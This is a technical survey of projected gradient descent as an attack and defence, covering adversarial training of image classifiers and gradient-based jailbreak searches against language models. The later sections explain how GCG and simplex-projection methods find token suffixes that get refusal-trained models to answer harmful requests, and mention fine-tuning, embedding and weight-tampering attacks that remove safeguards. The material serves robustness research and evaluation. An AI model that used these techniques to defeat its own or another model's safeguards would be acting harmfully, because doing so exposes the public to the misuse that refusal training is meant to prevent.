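# Projected gradient descent as attack and defence: perturbing the inputs, activations and weights of neural networks and language models

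## Projected gradient descent and the places in a model where it can act

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for optimising a function when the answer has to stay inside an allowed set. It takes a step along the function's gradient, returns to the nearest allowed point if the step has gone outside, and repeats. Researchers use it to search for the small change, or perturbation, that does a neural network the most harm, such as a faint pattern that makes an image classifier label a photograph of a pig as an airliner. PGD is also used for defence in adversarial training, where developers train a network on the worst perturbations they can find for its current weights, hoping that later attackers will find fewer that work. Researchers first used this approach mainly on image classifiers. In language models, they can perturb the prompt, the vectors that pass between layers, or the stored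 weights. It is still unclear whether training against these perturbations makes language models more robust or whether PGD mainly exposes weaknesses that remain.

### The algorithm

A network computes its output from an input x and its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits a desired answer y. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and for a language model it is the same quantity for a chosen piece of text. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each coordinate of x or θ increases. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker who works on the input holds the weights fixed and changes x to raise it, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial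 Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

Without some limit this would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the pig with a picture of an airliner. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a vector. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. A budget should be stated with its norm because the same change can have very different sizes in different norms. For example, a change of 0.3 in each of the 784 pixels of a small image measures 0.3 in ℓ∞, 8.4 in ℓ2 and about 235 in ℓ1.

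Write δ for the perturbation and S for the set of all δ within budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step of PGD is

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

∇L is the gradient with respect to the input at the current point, the sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which returns the nearest point of S. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, taking 40 steps of 0.01. For small colour photographs, with pixels from 0 to 255, they trained against attacks with a budget of 8 and seven steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so a search that keeps going in one direction reaches the boundary of S, and the projection stops it from going further.

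The projection takes little compute for the common norms. The 2019 paper *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* gives the formulas. In ℓ∞, the attacker clips each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. In ℓ2, if δ is too long, the attacker shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction. The ℓ1 projection takes a little more work. If δ is too long, the attacker subtracts a common threshold from the size of every coordinate and sets to zero any whose size is below the threshold, which is chosen so that the result has ℓ1 norm ε. Tokens are discrete, so they need a different allowed set, and some attacks on language models project onto mixtures of tokens.

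The predecessor of PGD is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. This works well if the slope at the starting point is a good guide to the whole neighbourhood. Often it isn't, and PGD then works better because it recomputes the gradient after every step.

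Cevher (2024) remarks in lecture slides on the mathematics of data that the name "projected gradient descent" is slightly wrong, since an attacker who raises the loss is doing ascent. The name fits if the procedure is treated as descent on the negative loss. With language models, the attacker often does lower the loss, by choosing a compliant answer as y and making it more probable.

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which is not guaranteed to be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart but had similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. A successful PGD attack therefore proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed attack is only evidence that it has none,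 and that evidence is weaker if the attacker took few steps.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

A linear classifier computes the weighted sum w·x and predicts the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. If y is the true label, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right, and its size is how far it can fall before the prediction flips. The usual losses fall as the margin grows, so raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin.

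With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and the label +1, the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and takes steps of 0.2. The loss rises when the first coordinate of x falls and the second grows, so the first step gives δ = (−0.2, +0.2) and a margin of 0.9. The second step would reach (−0.4, +0.4), which is outside the budget, so clipping brings it back to (−0.3, +0.3), where the margin is 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6. Further steps end at the same corner.

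No other perturbation within the budget lowers the margin more. The change in margin is y(w·δ), a sum of terms each no lower than −ε|wᵢ|, so the margin can fall by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or ε‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches that limit by setting every δᵢ to −yε·sign(wᵢ). Here the limit is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is the drop from 1.5 to 0.6. For budgets in other norms, the largest drop is still ε times a norm of w. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states that a budget in the ℓp norm pairs with the dual ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ2 budget of 0.3 could therefore lower the margin by 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, to 0.83.

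The ℓ1 norm in this formula makes small perturbations dangerous. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if the input has n coordinates and the weights have average magnitude m, the attacker can shift the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% after a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel.

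Suppose the attacker perturbs the weights instead of x, with the same limit ε on each coordinate. The margin is y(w + v)·x, where v is the weight perturbation. Since w and x enter the product in the same way, the same argument applies with their roles exchanged. The worst v has coordinates −yε·sign(xᵢ) and reduces the margin by ε‖x‖₁. For this example, v = (−0.3, −0.3), which reduces the margin by 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, to 1.05.

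A second example shows how the two attacks differ. Let x' = (0, −2), also with label +1. Its margin is 2 under the original weights and 2.6 under the perturbed weights (1.7, −1.3), so the weight change that lowered the margin of x raised that of x'. The table gives the margins for this and some other choices.

| Perturbation | Margin of x | Margin of x' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2 |
| Inputs, δ = (−0.3, +0.3) added to each | 0.6 | 1.1 |
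| Weights, v = (−0.3, −0.3), worst for x | 1.05 | 2.6 |
| Weights, v = (0, +0.3), worst for x' | 1.65 | 1.4 |
| Weights, v = (−0.3, +0.3), worst for the two together | 1.35 | 1.4 |

An attacker who perturbs the inputs can pick a new δ for every example, but one who perturbs the weights must pick a single v for all of them. The two examples here get the same δ because the model is linear and their labels agree. An example labelled −1 would get the opposite δ, and in a deep network the gradient also changes from input to input. The best shared v lowers the two margins by 0.75 in total, whereas separate choices would have lowered them by 0.45 and 0.6, a total of 1.05. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) therefore calls the input perturbation a "local" worst case and the weight perturbation a "global" one. Some theory drops the requirement that all inputs share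 one v. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) take the worst weights for each sample separately, which is more pessimistic than any single edit could be.

Much of this holds in deep networks, but only approximately or as a bound. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for small ε, an input perturbation of size ε can raise the loss of any differentiable network by about ε times the dual norm of the loss's input gradient. Tsai and colleagues prove that changing each weight in the last layer by up to ε moves the margin between two classes by at most 2ε times the ℓ1 norm of the vector entering that layer. The factor of 2 arises because the attacker can lower the weights of one class while raising those of the other. For earlier layers, the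 bound also includes the sizes of the later layers' weights, which can amplify the change before it reaches the output.

The comparison of 0.6 with 1.05 depends on units, so it doesn't show that inputs are the weaker point. If we multiply x by 10 and divide w by 10, the margin is still 1.5, but a budget of 0.3 now lets PGD lower it by 0.09 through the input and by 4.5 through the weights. Deep networks with the common ReLU activation have the same freedom, since scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* therefore sets the weight budget as a fraction of the norm of each layer's weights. A budget of 0.3, or "a small perturbation", means different things in different places where PGD can act.

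### Tokens, embeddings, activations and weights

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of d numbers, so a prompt of n tokens becomes a d × n matrix. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, write the whole model as M(E(T(x))), where T is the tokeniser, E the embedding step and M everything after it. Inside M, each layer takes in a set of vectors and passes a new set to the next layer. These vectors, called hidden activations, exist only while the model runs and differ from prompt to prompt. The weights are the stored parameters that define the layers and the embedding table, and they don't change with the prompt.

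Changing a prompt's tokens or perturbing the embeddings of that one prompt is an intervention at the input level, because M does not change. Editing the stored embedding table is a weight change, because it affects every later prompt that contains the edited tokens. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead count embedding perturbations as tampering with the model, alongside changes to activations and weights. This grouping makes practical sense because a user cannot type a vector that lies between two tokens.

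The access an attacker needs depends on the level they perturb, and finding a perturbation may take more access than delivering it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where a user can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which includes access to the weights, activations and gradients. PGD needs gradients, but an attacker can compute them on a model they hold themselves and use them to find an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that makes a model comply with the request before it. They can then type the suffix into someone else's chat window, where it may also work.

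To perturb embeddings, an attacker needs an interface that accepts vectors instead of text. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, accepts embeddings only if the operator enables the option, and its documentation advises doing so only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine. Activations are even harder to reach from outside. In practice, the attacker has to run the model or have an auditing arrangement that allows arbitrary operations on it but prevents copying its parameters.

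Attackers can reach a model's weights in several ways. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model may sell fine-tuning, meaning further training on the customer's own data, which lets customers change the weights indirectly. Weights can also leak. All of these give the attacker a model to misuse. Other attackers tamper with the copy that other people will run. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer, a compromised publishing account and someone intercepting a download as possible sources of such tampering. An attacker can also flip individual bits in the memory that holds the weights.

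Whether a model is open or closed therefore determines which of these attacks are realistic. The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users of an open-weight model can trivially switch off external filters, and that no one can recall copies already in circulation.

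Ordinary users can't perturb the embeddings or activations of a closed model, but Che and colleagues justify testing such attacks by the engineering principle of testing a structure under heavier loads than it will meet in use. The prompts an evaluator tries give only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. An attack with more freedom may reveal a problem before someone finds a prompt that triggers it, though experiments are needed to establish whether it does so reliably.

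### What the attacks try to undo

In refusal training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests, usually by training it further on examples of such requests and suitable refusals. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to answer anyway. The 2025 survey *LLM Security* uses the word only for manipulation of the prompt, while Dubey and colleagues also apply it to changes made inside the model.

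The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer, according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person or another model, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites work that found no consensus on how to decide whether an attack succeeded. The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Dubey and colleagues count an attack on a request as successful if any run, normally out of 20, gives an unsafe answer. Under that rule, an attack that works 5% of the time would score about 64% over 20 independent attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates compare different quantities. Rates from different papers seldom support a ranking, but a difference measured within one paper, with the same judge and number of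 attempts, is more trustworthy.

Unlearning is training that is meant to go deeper than refusal by removing particular knowledge from a model, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, while leaving the rest intact. Evaluators typically test it by asking the model exam questions on the forbidden subject before and after an attack.

A fine-tuning attack trains the weights further to remove a model's safeguards or restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. It is gradient descent on the weights, usually without the projection, because the attacker does not need to keep the change small. The relevant budget is instead the number of training examples and steps.

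## Adversarial training of image classifiers and how it has held up

Researchers have tested adversarial training longest on image classifiers, where attacks take little compute and the limit on the perturbation's size is easy to state. Mądry and colleagues gave the method the form that most later work uses. Other researchers have since spent years attacking networks trained this way and building more robust ones.

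### The objective and the training loop

In place of the ordinary loss on each example, Mądry and colleagues minimised the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples (x, y) drawn from the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD carries out, and the outer minimum is training the network against it.

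Solving this problem exactly would guarantee that no perturbation in S could change the network's classification of any image whose inner maximum is below log 2 (about 0.69), because the correct label would keep a probability above one half. PGD can miss the highest loss, so training with it gives no such guarantee.

The training loop has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, choose a random starting δ within the budget.
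3. Take a fixed number of PGD steps on δ, holding the weights still.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, treating each δ as a constant.
5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, discard the perturbations and return to step 1.

The attack has to be rerun for every batch, because a perturbation that caused a misclassification under the old weights may not do so under the new ones. This adds a lot of compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the compute for a training step with the usual 10-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. The loop doesn't require image inputs, and developers of language models have applied it to token embeddings.

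### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The fourth step treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and moves when they change. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. Write φ(θ) for the inner maximum on one example. If a single perturbation δ* attains that maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

and the movement of δ* makes no difference to the slope. For a one-dimensional example, let the loss be 2θδ − δ². If the budget allows it, the worst δ is θ itself, so φ(θ) = θ², which has slope 2θ. Differentiating the original loss with δ held fixed gives 2δ, which is also 2θ at the worst point. The two agree because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum, so a small shift in δ* has no first-order effect.

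The theorem assumes that the gradient with respect to the weights varies continuously and that the attacker has found a true maximum. Deep networks with ReLU units violate the first condition because a ReLU has a kink at zero, and PGD violates the second because it finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues replied that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. They added that a local maximum is still the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. Still, the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* acknowledges, and the justification for the update is that it works in practice.

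Even if the attacker finds the exact maximum, training can go wrong when several perturbations tie for it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample that disproves the claim by Mądry and colleagues that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. To see how such a step can fail, suppose two perturbations give losses of a + 2b and a − 2b, where a and b are weights. The losses tie at b = 0. The gradient of the first is (1, 2), so a step of size η against it lowers a by η and b by 2η. The first loss falls by 5η but the second rises by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises however small the step is. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), would have lowered both losses.

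Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy that uses several strong perturbations at once and searches for the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent, as described in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). However, they report that plain PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations, and that current theory cannot explain why.

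### Results on digits and photographs

Mądry and colleagues used the budgets and step counts given earlier to train networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The digit classifier got 98.8% of clean images right and 93.2% under an attack like the one used in training. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% when the attacker took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. The photograph classifier got 87.3% of clean images right, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

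On CIFAR-10, they also compared two network sizes and three kinds of training. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on images perturbed by either the one-step fast gradient sign method or 20 steps of PGD. The wide network has layers ten times as wide as the small one's.

| Network | Training | Clean | One step | 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
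| Small | One-step attack | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Small | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training against the one-step attack gave no protection against PGD. Both networks trained this way classified images perturbed in one step more accurately than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues explain that a one-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them.

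Size matters because a robust network needs a more complicated boundary between classes. The boundary has to separate whole boxes of perturbed images, one around each photograph, rather than just the photographs themselves. On CIFAR-10, the wider network gained about 8 points of clean accuracy under PGD training but only 2 points of robust accuracy. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image after PGD training, although they could learn the task from clean images.

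The researchers also found that the digit classifier's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which had become a simple threshold. A pixel far enough below the threshold therefore had no effect, however the attacker changed it. Thresholding probably suits digits, which are mostly black and white, better than photographs. When the researchers built such filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

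### The conjecture about first-order attacks

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD should be robust to all first-order attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient. This should hold if no such attack finds much higher losses than PGD does. They compared this to cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

Their main evidence was the experiment with 100,000 random restarts, which they ran on five images from each dataset, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The losses clustered without outliers in both cases, and the whole cluster was much lower after adversarial training. They also tried other attacks on the trained networks. PGD with a different loss function reduced the photograph classifier's accuracy to 46.8%, close to the 45.8% under standard PGD, while perturbations computed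 on a separately trained copy of the network reduced it to 64.2%.

For networks trained with PGD, the conjecture has held up well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the CIFAR-10 defence again and reduced its accuracy to 47%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, now lists a network from the original paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, two of which are improved versions of PGD. Years of work on attacks have therefore lowered the original 45.8% by less than 2 percentage points. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 steps of PGD with a suitable loss usually leave accuracy only about 1 point higher than AutoAttack does.

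But PGD isn't a reliable test of every defence. The argument for the conjecture depends on gradient steps leading to higher losses, and a defence can prevent that without making the network more robust.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues say that a defence relies on obfuscated gradients when its design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. They studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust to an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

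Some of the defences used an operation with no useful derivative, which produces what the researchers call shattered gradients. An example is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding from 50% to zero. A version that added adversarial training had scored 80%, and the new attack reduced it to 30%, which is worse than PGD training without the encoding. The developers had trained that version against a weaker attack,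 which left it vulnerable to the stronger one.

Other defences used randomness. One randomly resized and padded each image before classification, so a gradient computed for one random choice of size and padding was of little use against the next. Its developers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they thought it was computationally impossible to attack a much larger range of random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random choices at each step, a method called expectation over transformation.

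A defence can also pass each image through a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it, and its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack. The attackers used BPDA to bypass the long computation, and accuracy fell to 9%.

PGD training held up against the attacks because it adds nothing to the network that would hide the gradient. The attacks progressed normally and succeeded on about half the images, as the original paper had reported. A related method, which trained on perturbations made for an earlier network, also held up, but its claimed accuracy was only about 16% at half the perturbation limit.

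Adversarial training can still accidentally produce misleading gradients if the inner attack is too weak, as the one-step results on CIFAR-10 show. This remains a problem for "fast" methods, which save compute by shortening the inner attack, usually to a single step. They are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network abruptly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong fast method failed in about half of its runs without a safeguard, but with one it completed all four runs and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A multi-step PGD method still did better, using several times as much compute.

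### Rules for evaluating a defence

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network work better than attacks with it.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations that gradient methods miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images, although the attacker could replace the image entirely.

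The thermometer encoding paper had itself reported such a sign. The defence was 67% accurate against perturbations transferred from another network, well below its 80% accuracy against the paper's own attack, which had full access to the defended network.

These signs don't catch every case, so Athalye and colleagues also set out rules for testing. Developers should state what the attacker knows and make a precise claim, such as 90% accuracy within a given perturbation budget. They should then try an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, and try again if they change the defence. They shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's compute, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one adds no robustness.

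Evaluations should also combine the results of several attacks image by image. If one attack fools the network on the first half of a test set and another fools it on the second half, the network has 50% accuracy against each attack alone, but an attacker who tries both can fool it on every image.

The RobustBench leaderboard asks for models that involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop, because defences with those features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. It also invites adaptive attacks to supplement AutoAttack, and its results for MeanSparse show why they are needed. MeanSparse, an operator that removes small variations from a trained network's activations, appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack using BPDA then reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the model without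 the operator. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adaptive attack, compared with 42.66% for the model it was added to.

Developers of defences for language models have often not tested them against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most.

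### Robust overfitting and the cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which training past a certain point makes the network less robust on new images while its robustness on the training images keeps improving. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this in a medium-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images rose sharply when the learning rate was first reduced, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and then declined. A common precaution is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and keep the best version of the network. Adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training, is meant to narrow the gap between training and test robustness.

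Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to the min–max objective. The attacker in that objective raises the loss, which is only a proxy for whether the network makes a mistake. They propose an attacker that directly seeks misclassification, while training still lowers the loss. Robust overfitting disappeared with this change in the experiment above, but one experiment doesn't establish that the objective is the only cause.

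Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with ordinary networks. The RobustBench models averaged 87.5% on clean images, 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and 12 points below the best ordinary network. The ten most robust models averaged 93.7%, about 6 points below the best ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between robust and ordinary networks of similar design grew to 17.5 points. Some developers reduce this loss by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. RobustBench lists one such combination at 95.19% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack.

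Adversarial training mainly protects a classifier against the kind of perturbation used in training. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier dropped sharply when perturbations went slightly beyond the training limit of 0.3, and Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection against attacks bounded in another norm.

### The best current results

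As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. The perturbation budget is still 8/255, so this result is comparable with the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Bartoldson and colleagues set the record in 2024 with essentially the same training loop, using 10 steps of PGD and a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy. The main difference was scale. They generated 300 million synthetic images, mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train a much larger network.

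In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise and a smoothing filter in front of an adversarially trained network and reported 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, above the 2024 record. The method probably doesn't beat that record, because accuracy fell to 73.00%, below the record, when the attack averaged its gradients over the noise. The researchers suspect that the filter hides some of the gradient, but their method used less training compute and still helped under an attack designed to get around the filter.

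Greater scale alone is unlikely to make image classifiers fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of more than 200 training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what the record model used.

The predicted limit near 90% may be partly due to the test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named by the original label, with some now looking like a different object. Without those 727 images, the model's score rises to 79.49%. Assuming that people would get all the other attacked images right, the researchers put average human accuracy on the full test at 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The study had only three participants,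 all from the research team, but it suggests that a budget of 8 out of 255 sometimes lets the attacker change what the picture shows.

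## Searching for adversarial prompts with projected gradient descent

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change a prompt in small steps the way PGD changes an image. Trying every combination is infeasible, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

Jailbreaks of this kind usually have no ε either. The attacker keeps the harmful request unchanged and can write anything in the suffix, so only the suffix's length in tokens is limited. Most attackers lower the loss on an affirmative opening, such as a sentence agreeing to help, hoping that the model will continue to comply once it has started.

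### Using gradients to propose swaps

The attacker can still compute a gradient by writing each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. The multiplication also works with fractional entries, so the attacker can differentiate the loss with respect to each entry and estimate how it would change if another token gained weight.

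In greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, these estimates only decide which swaps to try. One step goes as follows, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues explain in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025):

1. Compute the gradient for every possible token at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative gradients.
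3. Build a set of candidate suffixes, usually 512, each of which replaces one token with a random choice from the shortlist for its position.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The fourth part is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a very small shift of weight, while a swap moves all the weight from one token to another. The gradient estimates help, since swaps proposed at random gave the worst results in Geisler and colleagues' tests. But most of the compute goes into checking the candidate swaps. On Llama 3 8B, a step took about 1.3 seconds, including 1.2 seconds for checking candidates. A standard attack of 500 steps tests 256,000 candidates.

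Suffixes found on one model often work on others, according to *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026). *FlashRT* (2026) notes that most leading white-box attacks still build on GCG and share its computational demands.

### From tokens to mixtures of tokens

The alternative, called continuous relaxation, is to optimise over fractional entries directly and turn them into real tokens later. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) describes two early versions. The gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) learns a probability distribution over tokens for each position, using a smooth approximation to random sampling. PEZ keeps a continuous embedding for each position, but runs the model on the nearest real tokens and applies the resulting gradient to the continuous embeddings.

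Neither had much success against models with refusal training. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) argued in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that this was due to the error introduced by the relaxation. An attacker can find a mixture of tokens that works very well but loses its effect when rounded to real tokens. GBDA's random samples come close to single tokens, but nothing forces the underlying distribution to do so.

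Their version gives each position a row of weights, one per token, that are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such rows is the probability simplex. With three tokens it is a triangle whose corners are the real tokens. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, so the attacker can't leave the region between real embeddings, as attacks that perturb embeddings freely can. Each step has four parts:

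1. Move the weights against the gradient of the loss.
2. Project each row back onto the simplex.
3. If a row is spread too evenly over several tokens, push it towards a corner. This is the entropy projection.
4. Round each row to its likeliest token, run the model on the rounded prompt, and save that prompt if it has the lowest loss so far.

The search then continues from the unrounded weights. A step may leave the rounded prompt unchanged, whereas every GCG step changes a token.

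### The projections worked by hand

Suppose the list has three tokens and a gradient step has produced the row (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), which adds up to 1.3 and has a negative entry. The simplex projection subtracts a common threshold from every entry and sets negative results to zero, much like the ℓ1 projection described earlier. All three entries can't stay positive, because the threshold would then be 0.1 and the last entry would be −0.2. With two positive entries, the threshold is (0.9 + 0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.2, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

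A softmax, the usual way of turning numbers into probabilities, would have given about (0.49, 0.33, 0.18). A softmax never produces an exact zero, so every token in the list would keep some weight. *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs*, a programmer's blog post, gives this as a reason to prefer the projection when the aim is to end with single tokens.

The entropy projection uses the Gini index, S(p) = 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0 when one token has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. For (0.7, 0.3, 0) it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. Let the target be 0.32. If k tokens have non-zero weight, let c be the row that gives each of them 1/k. Expanding the square shows that

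‖p − c‖² = Σpᵢ² − 1/k = 1 − S(p) − 1/k

A row therefore has low entropy when it is far from the centre c. It meets a target S* if its distance from c is at least R, where R² = 1 − S* − 1/k. A row that is closer has too much entropy, and the projection pushes it outward to distance R.

In the example, c is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the distance is √0.08, or about 0.28, and R is √0.18, or about 0.42. R is 1.5 times the distance, so the projection multiplies the difference (0.2, −0.2, 0) by 1.5 and adds the result to c. This gives (0.8, 0.2, 0), which has an entropy of exactly 0.32. Rounding then picks the first token.

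Stretching can push an entry below zero. The attacker then repeats the simplex projection, and the result may miss the target entropy. For example, one pass from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives about (0.77, 0.23, 0), with an entropy of 0.35. A second pass would give (0.8, 0.2, 0).

The pseudocode in the 2024 paper appears to have the test reversed. It leaves a row alone if its distance is at most R and rescales it otherwise. This would leave (0.7, 0.3, 0) unchanged and pull (0.9, 0.1, 0) back to (0.8, 0.2, 0), even though its entropy of 0.18 already meets the target. The inequality is probably a misprint, because the 2025 paper says the purpose is to keep the weights close to one-hot. But the 2025 paper repeats the inequality, and the blog post copies it into working code.

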